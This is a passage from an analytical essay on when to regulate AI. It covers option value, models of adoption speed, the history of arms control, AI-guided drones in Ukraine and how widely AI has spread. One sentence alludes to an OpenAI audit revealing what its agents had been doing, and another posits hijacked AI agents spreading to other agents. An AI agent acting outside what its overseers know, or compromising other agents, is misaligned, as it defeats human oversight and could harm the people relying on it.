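*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this kind of loss and predicts that a small improvement in AI can push people past a threshold at which their skill collapses, with recovery orders of magnitude slower than the loss. It also predicts that people are most vulnerable when the AI is perfectly reliable, because they never have to practise. These predictions still need to be tested by others, and real organisations may do better. In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It brought the training back in the 2010s, partly for fear of attacks on satellite navigation, while there were still people who could teach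 it.

*The enrichment paradox* recommends "fire drills" in which people work without the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests keeping independent fallback systems, experts and tested procedures for switching over. These measures cost money every year and will look wasteful while the AI works, so a manager with a tight budget has a reason to cut them.

#### Interests that defend the system

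When a city buys a program to detect welfare fraud, the supplier wants to keep the contract, and the officials who chose the program don't want to admit a mistake. Collingridge thought that people committed to an entrenched technology often manage to avoid criticism of it. Genus and Stirling write that this can happen when one side can afford more experts, a few experts dominate a field, or secrecy rules hide key facts. A mistaken threshold for safe exposure to environmental lead, for example, came from the field's leading authority in the 1930s.

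Secrecy is a bigger problem in the military. The officers who run a targeting program and the contractor who built it may be the only people allowed to see records of its errors.

People also defend rules. A law that requires audits creates jobs for auditors, who will want the law to stay in place. This mechanism can make both regulation and deployment hard to reverse.

#### Copies that nobody can recall

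A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can keep a copy. If it learns a year later that criminals are using the model to forge medical records, it can publish a safer version but can't delete the copies people already have.

The military example is a real one. Meta had no way to take back the Llama model behind ChatBIT, the Chinese army's system.

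Once a few people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall it, and further downloads make little difference to that. This is a strong reason to test a model before releasing it, but a poor reason to hurry once the weights are public. At that point, governments can still influence who has the hardware to run the model and whether developers release the next one.

#### Rivals who give up restraint

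Suppose two armies both require an operator to approve each drone strike. If one of them drops the rule, its drones can keep attacking when jamming cuts their radio link, while the other army's drones have to turn back. Keeping the rule now hurts the second army far more than it did when both armies followed it.

An insurer that has a person read every claim is in a similar position once its competitors use AI to pay claims in minutes. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also thought that competition narrows people's imagination, because rivals concentrate on getting further along the same path and stop looking for others.

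A rule that binds everyone removes this disadvantage. A national regulator can impose such a rule on insurers, but states need a treaty to bind their armies. Each additional state with autonomous weapons is one more that must agree to limits and that the others must monitor.

#### More decisions than people can check

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case can check 70 cases in a seven-hour day. If a benefits agency automates 7,000 decisions a day, it needs 100 reviewers or has to check less carefully. A military headquarters has the same problem if its officers can properly examine 20 targets a day and its software recommends 300. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) suggests that checking by hand may not work at this scale and that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks.

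As software spreads, doctors can keep overruling it only if their number keeps up with the number of scans. Control over the system as a whole is easier to maintain. A random sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate a program's error rate to within about three percentage points, whether it has made a hundred thousand decisions or ten million, and that is often precise enough to decide whether to withdraw it. But sampling doesn't help people whose cases were not in the sample, and it may miss rare fatal errors.

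### The value of being able to wait

If people will know more later, it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. In the first, someone decides whether to build on the land, and building is permanent. At the start of the second, they learn how much the building and the untouched land are each worth. If they have not yet built, they can choose whichever turned out better. Let A be the land's value with the building and B its value without. The gain from being able to use the new information is then:

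E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is called *quasi-option value*. It is never negative, and it does not require anyone to dislike risk.

Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI diagnostic program that it could never withdraw. In the second year, compared with not having the program, there is a 60% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 40% chance of an equally large harm. If the ministry adopts the program now, the expected value for that year is 2. If it waits a year, it can see whether the program does good before adopting it, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference, 4, is the quasi-option value. The ministry should adopt now only if the program's first year is worth more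 than 4.

Waiting has this value only if the decision-maker can still choose either way later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies adopting AI, cites this as a condition for treating a postponed decision as an option. A government that lets AI spread while promising to regulate it later might lose that option without noticing, if hospitals become unable to manage without AI.

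The same reasoning can count against early regulation. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when people must buy equipment with only one purpose. If a safety rule makes every hospital buy specialised hardware, repealing the rule won't recover the money. Arrow and Fisher's result is a reason to prefer whichever action people can undo, which may or may not be regulation.

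### Slow adoption and the assumption behind it

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) extends this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one might be dangerous, and if it is, a disaster eventually reveals it. Sectors using the new technology then try to switch back, but some can't. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

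In this model, a sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain is greater than the product of three things: the chance of a disaster this year, the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, and what it would lose by being stuck. If sectors can always switch back, the chance of getting stuck is zero, so the product is zero too. Every sector should then adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive, however likely a disaster is. Going slowly therefore makes sense in this model only if a sector might be unable to switch back.

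In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology get stuck with it. A sector that adopts straight away therefore has about a 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck in a disaster (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). Even the least dangerous sector would then lose the equivalent of 50 years of its current output. Their formula implies that this sector should at first hold off unless the new technology is at least 25% more productive than the old one. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

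In the model, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the new technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The long-run benefits are also so large that a short delay loses only a small part of them.

The 40 years should not be read as a forecast, because Acemoglu and Lensman say the right numbers are hugely uncertain and they chose the 50% chance of getting stuck as an illustration. Their example of irreversibility is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they clearly harm learning. That is plausible, because pupils can use chatbots at home. A bail algorithm seems easier to remove, since a court could stop using it next week if its judges still know how to decide without it.

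In the model, companies also adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more, while letting other sectors use it.

### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms show up only through use, and that more use makes them more likely to show up.

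Suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 a year, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. If everyone adopts it, the expected result in the first year is 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2. During that year, people also learn whether it is harmful. If they can then abandon it, they keep it only when it is safe, so the second year is worth 0.7 on average and the two-year total is +0.5. If they can't abandon it, the second year is also worth −0.2 and the total is −0.4. Adopting this technology everywhere is therefore worthwhile only if people can later abandon it.

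Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, learning from use favours faster adoption. When adoption is irreversible, people who expect the technology to be good should be more cautious at first. Those who are moderately pessimistic may still want to use it a little to find out whether it is good.

The right assumption depends on the system. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well when the laboratory resembles the real world, and less well when AI changes how people behave. A hospital can test a program on old scans before any patient depends on it. A school will probably have to try a tutoring program on real pupils, but it can start with one year group. Learning about autonomous weapons by using them is much harder to defend, because the evidence of harm may be civilian deaths.

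*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by using a technology and by waiting. It assumes that a company can expand the technology but never shrink it, and that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. The company may also care too little about harm or gain too much from success. The regulator's best policy in this model is to cap how far the company can expand the technology in each period, and to adjust the cap as evidence comes in.

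A company that cares too little about harm will tend to expand too fast, and the cap prevents this. If such a company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it probably knows something worrying, and the public benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or wants. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to abandon later.

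The proof does not establish where the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI's July audit showed what its agents had been doing.

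### When the cost of delay multiplies

Kolt and colleagues argue that in highly connected systems the harm from delay is often "multiplicative", as when it doubles each week, while the burden of acting early is often only additive. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing borders works much better before the disease has spread.

If an attacker takes over ten AI agents and the number doubles each week as they infect others, the attacker will have 2,560 after eight weeks. If a regulator makes companies add an unnecessary safeguard over the same period, they pay for eight weeks of it. Automated weapons that respond to one another could escalate much as the infections do, but over minutes instead of weeks.

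This argument applies only where harm spreads from one system to another. A flawed diagnostic program used separately in 50 hospitals does about 50 times as much damage as in one, but the damage does not grow exponentially. Kolt and colleagues accept that the degree of interconnection is central, but they leave measuring it in particular settings to others.

Concentrated wealth can also compound. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested the same redistributive tax with different start dates in a simulated economy. The later the tax began, the more unequal the economy ended up, and the added inequality grew faster than the delay. The paper describes its magnitudes as illustrative, so the direction of this result is more informative than its size.

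The pandemic comparison also complicates the case for urgent action. Closing borders achieves little once a disease is everywhere, and Kolt and colleagues say the case for strong intervention in AI may likewise weaken with time. Past growth is no reason to rush once a harm has spread as far as it can.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a government is deciding whether to regulate an AI system now or wait until it knows whether the system is harmful. The probability of harm is p = 0.1. If the government waits and the system proves harmful, the country suffers interim harm of h = 5 and then pays K = 100s² to withdraw it, where s is the share of organisations using the system by then. Doubling adoption therefore quadruples the withdrawal cost. The expected cost of waiting is p(h + K).

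Acting early prevents the harm and costs 2 whether or not the system is harmful. If 20% of organisations have adopted the system by the time the harm appears, K is 4 and waiting costs 0.1 × (5 + 4) = 0.9, so waiting is better. If 80% have adopted it, K is 64 and waiting costs 0.1 × (5 + 64) = 6.9, so acting early is much better. Both options cost the same at about 39% adoption.

Now suppose the government can't undo its early rules. If the system is safe, which has a 90% chance, the country permanently gives up benefits worth 6. The expected loss from acting early is then 2 + (0.9 × 6) = 7.4, so waiting is again the better choice, even at 80% adoption.

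| Adoption when harm appears | Cost of waiting | Cost of early rules that can be undone | Cost of early rules that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.9 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10.5 | 2 | 7.4 |

Permanent rules are still better than waiting if adoption will exceed about 83%. They are also better at 80% adoption if the probability of harm is 0.2 instead of 0.1, since the loss is then 13.8 from waiting and 6.8 from acting early.

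Most real rules that prove unnecessary might be repealed or might become permanent. At 80% adoption, acting early is better unless an unnecessary rule has more than about a 91% chance of becoming permanent. At 50% adoption, waiting is better if that chance is above about 19%.

The argument for acting early therefore depends on deployment being harder to reverse than regulation. Governments can sometimes reverse AI rules quickly. Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the October 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025. They expect the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend as a whole, though officials can update some of its provisions without passing a new law. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it combines early rules with ways of adapting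 them.

Deployment varies just as much. A regulator can probably wait for evidence about a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers and that nobody depends on yet. It has much less time when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, or when a hospital is about to dismiss the last people who can work without the software. Governments can also make mistakes easier to reverse by putting expiry dates on early rules and requiring hospitals and armies to keep a tested way of working without AI.

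## What do earlier technologies show about acting early?

Earlier technologies offer mixed evidence that control gets harder as a technology spreads, because some early rules have failed and some late ones have worked. States have banned weapons before anyone used them, then broken the ban in the next big war. They have also phased out gases that were already in almost every refrigerator in the world.

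### Weapons banned before they spread

Campaigners for early rules on AI weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers. In the early 1990s, lasers were becoming good enough that an army might have used them to blind enemy soldiers permanently. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which now hosts the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, banned lasers specifically designed to do this. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development, but no state had deployed a blinding one, according to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015). *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that no army had fielded one by 2022.

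Armies gave up very little under this ban. They may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and take a soldier out of the fight almost as effectively. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban has lasted partly because it is so narrow. It might have lasted just as well if states had agreed to it ten years later.

An earlier attempt to ban weapons in advance mostly failed. At The Hague in 1899, states banned expanding bullets, shells that spread poison gas, and explosives dropped from balloons. Only the ban on bullets held. The balloon ban ran for five years, and according to Watts, France, Germany, Japan and Russia all failed to ratify its renewal in 1907. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities.

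The ban on gas shells did not mention other ways of releasing gas. Near Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that a canister was not a projectile. Better drafting probably would not have saved the ban, since Germany had already fired gas shells twice, with little effect. By the end of the war, the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

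The delegates of 1899 correctly predicted which weapons would be dangerous, but they could not know how people would use them. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they focus on a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does, rather than on technical details. A treaty on AI weapons that described today's machine-learning methods could be out of date within a few years.

### Weapons banned after they spread

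In 1925 states agreed to ban the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, even though every major power in the First World War had used gas by 1918. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War, yet they hardly used gas on the battlefield, even while they were destroying each other's cities. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust.

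Another treaty in 1993 banned making and keeping chemical weapons and provided for inspections. By 2022, states had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. Syria's government used gas both before and after joining the treaty.

The late ban did much better than the early one partly because gas had become less attractive as a weapon. In 1915 both sides were desperate to break a stalemate and gas might have done it, but by 1939 they knew it would not. It had caused less than 1% of the deaths in the previous war, troops had masks, and any country that used it could expect the same in return. The ban was also simple. Scharre and Lamberth borrow the economist Thomas Schelling's point that enemies can both recognise "no gas" as a line without talking, whereas "some gas" leads to arguments about how much and where.

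Experience therefore helped the ban, but only after about 90,000 people had died. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) says he thinks this is usual, and that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. If he is right, early rules will be rare even where they would work, because few governments will give up a weapon before they have seen what it does.

Submarines are a better example for people who want to act early. Russia proposed banning them at a conference in 1899, when many delegates thought they would be useful only for defending coasts, but the conference voted the proposal down. In 1930 and 1936, states instead agreed that a submarine must warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it. But a submarine has to surface to do this, which makes it easy to ram or shoot, and it has no room for another ship's crew. Germany ordered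 its submarines to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but began abandoning the rules within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked better. Perhaps, but it would have had to hold in 1917, when German submarines came close to cutting off Britain's food. Countries broke the ban on gas shells when they had much less to gain.

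Anti-personnel mines had spread even further. A CCW protocol of 1980 required armies to keep mines away from civilians and to mark or record minefields, but many armies ignored it. Scharre and Lamberth use an estimate that there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. After a campaign by non-governmental organisations, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty of 1997, which banned the mines outright. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed over 53 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

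Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, with effect from that December or early 2026. The Straits Times attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats. Mines had become more useful to these countries, whose armies might have to slow down a Russian invasion, even though mines had not become more common there.

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* draws a different lesson from mines. It argues that limits on use would do more good than a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with them. One of its main examples is the stricter mines protocol that CCW members adopted in 1996. This argument is a fair reply to anyone who measures success by the number of signatures. But the 1980 rules achieved very little, and it is hard to tell how much the 1996 rules would have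 achieved by themselves, because states signed the Ottawa treaty only a year later.

### A survey of 44 attempts

These are famous cases, and someone could choose others to support either side. Scharre and Lamberth's broader summary table lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used.

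| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, some with exceptions | 24 |
| Mixed or partial | 5 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Held in the Cold War or just after, then collapsed | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 |

So 24 of the 41 attempts with a known outcome succeeded, but that does not mean a new treaty has a 59% chance. The table comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis, and the survey gives no rule for choosing cases. It probably misses many proposals that failed before anyone wrote a treaty. Some rows also overlap. The treaties that made Latin America and other regions nuclear-free appear under both nuclear tests and nuclear-free zones, and gas appears in four rows.

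More basically, nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. No state has put weapons on the Moon, for example, but none had much reason to. Successful limits can also lapse. The survey counts limits on US and Russian nuclear arsenals as a success, but the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats its expiry as a sign of how hard the politics have become, but still argues for arms control.

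Sorting the table by timing gives early action some support. At least seven of the successful bans covered things that states had barely fielded or not fielded at all:

- weapons in Antarctica
- weapons on the Moon
- weapons of mass destruction in space
- nuclear weapons on the seabed
- changing the environment as a method of war
- weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect
- blinding lasers

Most weapons that were successfully banned early had little proven military value, or armies had other ways to get the same result. Early bans on gas shells and bombing from balloons required armies to give up more, and they failed. Several successful bans came late, including those on mines and cluster munitions.

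Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes by how much states want a limit and how practical it is. States want a limit more when a weapon seems horrible and less when it is useful, and usefulness matters most. A limit is more practical when it is clear, armies can obey it in combat, rivals can check each other's compliance, and few countries have to agree. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little or no difference. Scharre and Lamberth reached these conclusions by comparing cases, so they cannot say how much weight each factor deserves.

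The table does closely fit one of their findings, that total bans tend to do better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Partial bans failed for bombing, submarines and mines, and had mixed results for incendiary weapons. This raises doubts about proposals to let armies use autonomous weapons under human supervision, because they also depend on armies respecting conditions in the middle of a war.

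### Weapons that tolerate regulation and weapons that resist it

Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, calls a weapon *regulation-tolerant* if its characteristics make states likely to accept limits on it, and *regulation-resistant* if they make states likely to refuse. He looks at six characteristics:

- **Effectiveness.** Weapons that win wars or reach enemies who were previously out of reach resist regulation. He thinks this may matter most.
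- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and bombing but resisted them for submarines and nuclear weapons.
- **Deployment.** States are somewhat more willing to limit weapons they have not yet fielded. Once a weapon is widespread they resist a ban, sometimes for decades, but may accept rules on its use.
- **Medical compatibility.** Weapons that cause wounds army doctors cannot easily treat are more tolerant.
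- **Disruptiveness.** Weapons that threaten to upset the military or social order resist regulation, even though powerful states often want to ban them.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust makes a weapon more tolerant, and campaigners can increase it, as they did with mines.

The same weapon can have traits of both kinds, and Watts accepts that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any of these traits. He also calls the link between deployment and tolerance of regulation tenuous. States rarely field weapons that plainly break the laws of war, so a weapon may be both undeployed and easy to ban because nobody wants it. This seriously weakens the laser ban as evidence that early action works.

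Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his criteria to weapons that choose their own targets. He found that some of their characteristics made them easier to regulate and others made them harder, but he thought the latter prevailed, especially because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He thought states were unlikely to agree on a specific treaty soon, and ten years later they still have not.

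Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, uses the distinction to compare military uses of AI in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to Chesterman, who reviewed the book, Maas doubts that states can usefully ban AI techniques, because they also have civilian uses or don't correspond to any one harm. He prefers to focus on what a system can do. Outright red lines have worked better in the past, but someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent. One red line, keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, seems to be gaining support.

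Watts's criteria are a sensible way to divide up military AI. A machine that could launch nuclear missiles looks fairly tolerant of regulation, since the danger is obvious and most governments would rather keep that decision for themselves. A cheap autonomous drone that jamming cannot stop looks very resistant, because it reaches enemies that other drones cannot and causes wounds that army doctors already treat.

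### Civilian technologies

Genetic engineering is the usual civilian example of early restraint. Scientists first spliced DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated risk and to put off the most dangerous work. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, then began relaxing them in 1978 as the work came to look safer.

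Asilomar shows that early rules can be temporary. Most of the dangers people feared seem to have been small, so we can't conclude that the rules prevented a disaster. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same public funder, and nobody yet had a large business to protect.

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that governments can still act successfully after a technology has spread widely. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the 1930s for refrigerators, and later for spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Every country has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

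Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. It闻 followed the scientific evidence quickly, but it came late in the spread of the gases. Several things made up for the late start. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Poorer countries received money to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

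Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference on the danger. Sales stopped, then resumed after a committee found no good grounds for a ban. The government did not begin a serious phase-down until the 1970s. Americans' average blood lead level then fell by more than three-quarters in little over a decade, partly because manufacturers also took lead out of food cans. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

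Governments could still control leaded gasoline after fifty years of use, and their controls worked quickly. But by then two generations of children had breathed in the lead. Holding a meeting early had not been enough to prevent this, because officials relied on weak evidence and made the wrong decision.

Social media may be harder to change than petrol, because people stay where their friends are. Chesterman blames two decades of inaction for the current struggle over its harms. The EU passed broad rules for platforms in 2022, and since December 2025 Australia has required some of them to keep out children under 16. It is too soon to say how well either measure will work.

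His example of acting too soon is the limit the United States placed on embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, after which the country fell behind. But supporters of the limit objected to destroying embryos, and waiting for more evidence about safety would not have changed their minds, so the limit is a better example of the downside of restriction than of bad timing.

### Timing, usefulness and checking

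Military usefulness explains the history of limits on weapons better than timing does. The best evidence comes from cases where a weapon stayed much the same but its usefulness changed. Armies used gas when they thought it might win a war and mostly avoided it when they knew it would not. Countries near Russia gave up mines during a calm period and wanted them back when the danger grew.

Guns are an older example. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them in the invasion of Korea in 1592. From 1607, Japan's new rulers, who had united the country and faced no serious foreign threat, restricted production so tightly that guns almost disappeared from Japanese warfare for 250 years. Henry VIII restricted gun ownership in England in 1523 but reversed the policy in 1543, when he went to war with France.

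Historians may call a weapon useless because armies gave it up, which would make this reasoning circular. The objection applies less to gas, which caused a small share of deaths in the First World War, before the ban succeeded.

Verification matters most when a weapon is useful and easy to hide. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while building a huge secret programme. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* draws a close parallel with AI. The ban on expanding bullets has no inspections either, but it has largely held because armies give up little by obeying it.

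Nuclear weapons show that being able to check compliance can partly make up for the difficulty of limiting a useful weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals for decades. It helped that satellites could count missile launchers and that only two countries had to agree. The 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also did better than many people expected. They had predicted 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, and there are now nine. Inspections helped, but so did the difficulty of building a bomb. Acting before the weapon spread probably did matter, because each new nuclear state would have given its neighbours a reason to build their own.

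Timing therefore matters less for weapons than whether armies can do without the weapon and whether cheating is easy to detect. An early ban is easier to agree on because no army depends on the weapon yet, but it probably won't last if armies come to need the weapon and cheating is hard to detect. For civilian technologies, timing has had more effect on how much damage people suffered than on whether governments could eventually take control.

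AI weapons are hard to limit because they are useful to armies and because compliance is hard to check. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a missile with AI can look exactly like one without it, and that a state could change its software after inspectors leave. They suggest limiting what outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. That would be much easier to check, but it would also ban the remotely piloted drones that armies in Ukraine now use every day.

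## How far has AI spread, and can it still be steered?

By December 2026, hundreds of millions of people were using AI every week and at least two armies had used it to help choose targets, but weapons that find their own targets were still rare. Developers can still withdraw most of the strongest models, but nobody can recall published model weights or the cheap computers that now guide some drones.

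### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials say the drone that killed them chose its final target without a pilot. These are the first civilian deaths Ukraine has attributed to a Russian drone of this kind, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

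Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that hit the city. They gave their findings to The New York Times, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists them. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain, which would have helped the drone stay on course. They also found code that they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

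The investigators infer that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked something to hit there, probably propane tanks. The reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reported that Nvidia confirmed the part was a Jetson Orin, but that shows only that the drone could have run such software. The missing antennas make a pilot very unlikely, but a drone without a pilot might simply fly to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The most important evidence is therefore the target-recognition code, but the public has only the investigators' account of it.

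Even if they are right, a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software only chose where to hit it. Newsbeast reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. The operator's choice probably endangered the victims more than the software's did. But a pilot watching the video might have seen people and turned away, which nobody could do in this strike. Gisel, the ICRC's arms specialist, said in August that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons targeting human beings. The strike does not necessarily contradict that statement, because the drone seems to have been targeting tanks of gas.

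### How common AI weapons are

Russia has at least two other drones with similar equipment. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the V2U, which navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia wanted this ability because jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. The V2U contains an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese parts, most of them ordinary commercial products. Ukrainian forces intercepted the other model, the MS001, in the Sumy region.

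Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Meduza writes that both armies are still experimenting and have so far used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack. An operator picks the target, so in the Pentagon's terms a human is still in the loop. The software then locks on to the target, and the drone can hit it even if jamming cuts the radio link.

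In 2025, the drone software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits that year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. Ukraine planned to buy around 4.5 million small attack drones in the same year for about $2.6 billion, a little under $600 each. Auterion's kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred of them. Other companies sell similar kits, so the total share of drones with such guidance was higher.

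Activists told AP in November 2026 that widespread rollout of drones that strike independently "hasn't happened". They have little reason to play down the danger, although saying there is still time does help their campaign for a treaty. Their description fits what is known about Ukraine, but it could go out of date quickly. A drone that can follow a truck chosen by its pilot already has the camera and much of the computing power it would need to look for trucks by itself, so an army might convert thousands of drones with a software update.

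Targeting software that only makes recommendations has spread further. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to bomb. The Israeli army said that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that it did not use AI to identify militants. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed in 2026 that it had used "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover any of this software, even if officers checked its recommendations carelessly.

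### Civilian AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Government use is growing too. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Uses of generative AI, which produces text and images, rose from 32 to 282.

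These counts measure how widely AI has spread, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone could still give it up. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals can stop tomorrow. An agency that uses AI to summarise meetings could probably stop within a week, but one that has replaced its caseworkers with AI could not, and both are counted the same way. To judge how much time is left to act, governments would need to know which services can still run without AI, and they do not routinely track this.

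AI is also spreading among people who attack public services. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The country's cyber security centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. This is only one month of data, and victims may also have become quicker to notice AI or blame it.

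Tests of the models also show rapid progress. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete by itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute first found this length doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 found it doubling in under five. That length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and more than fivefold at the faster one. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still.

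### AI that helps to build AI

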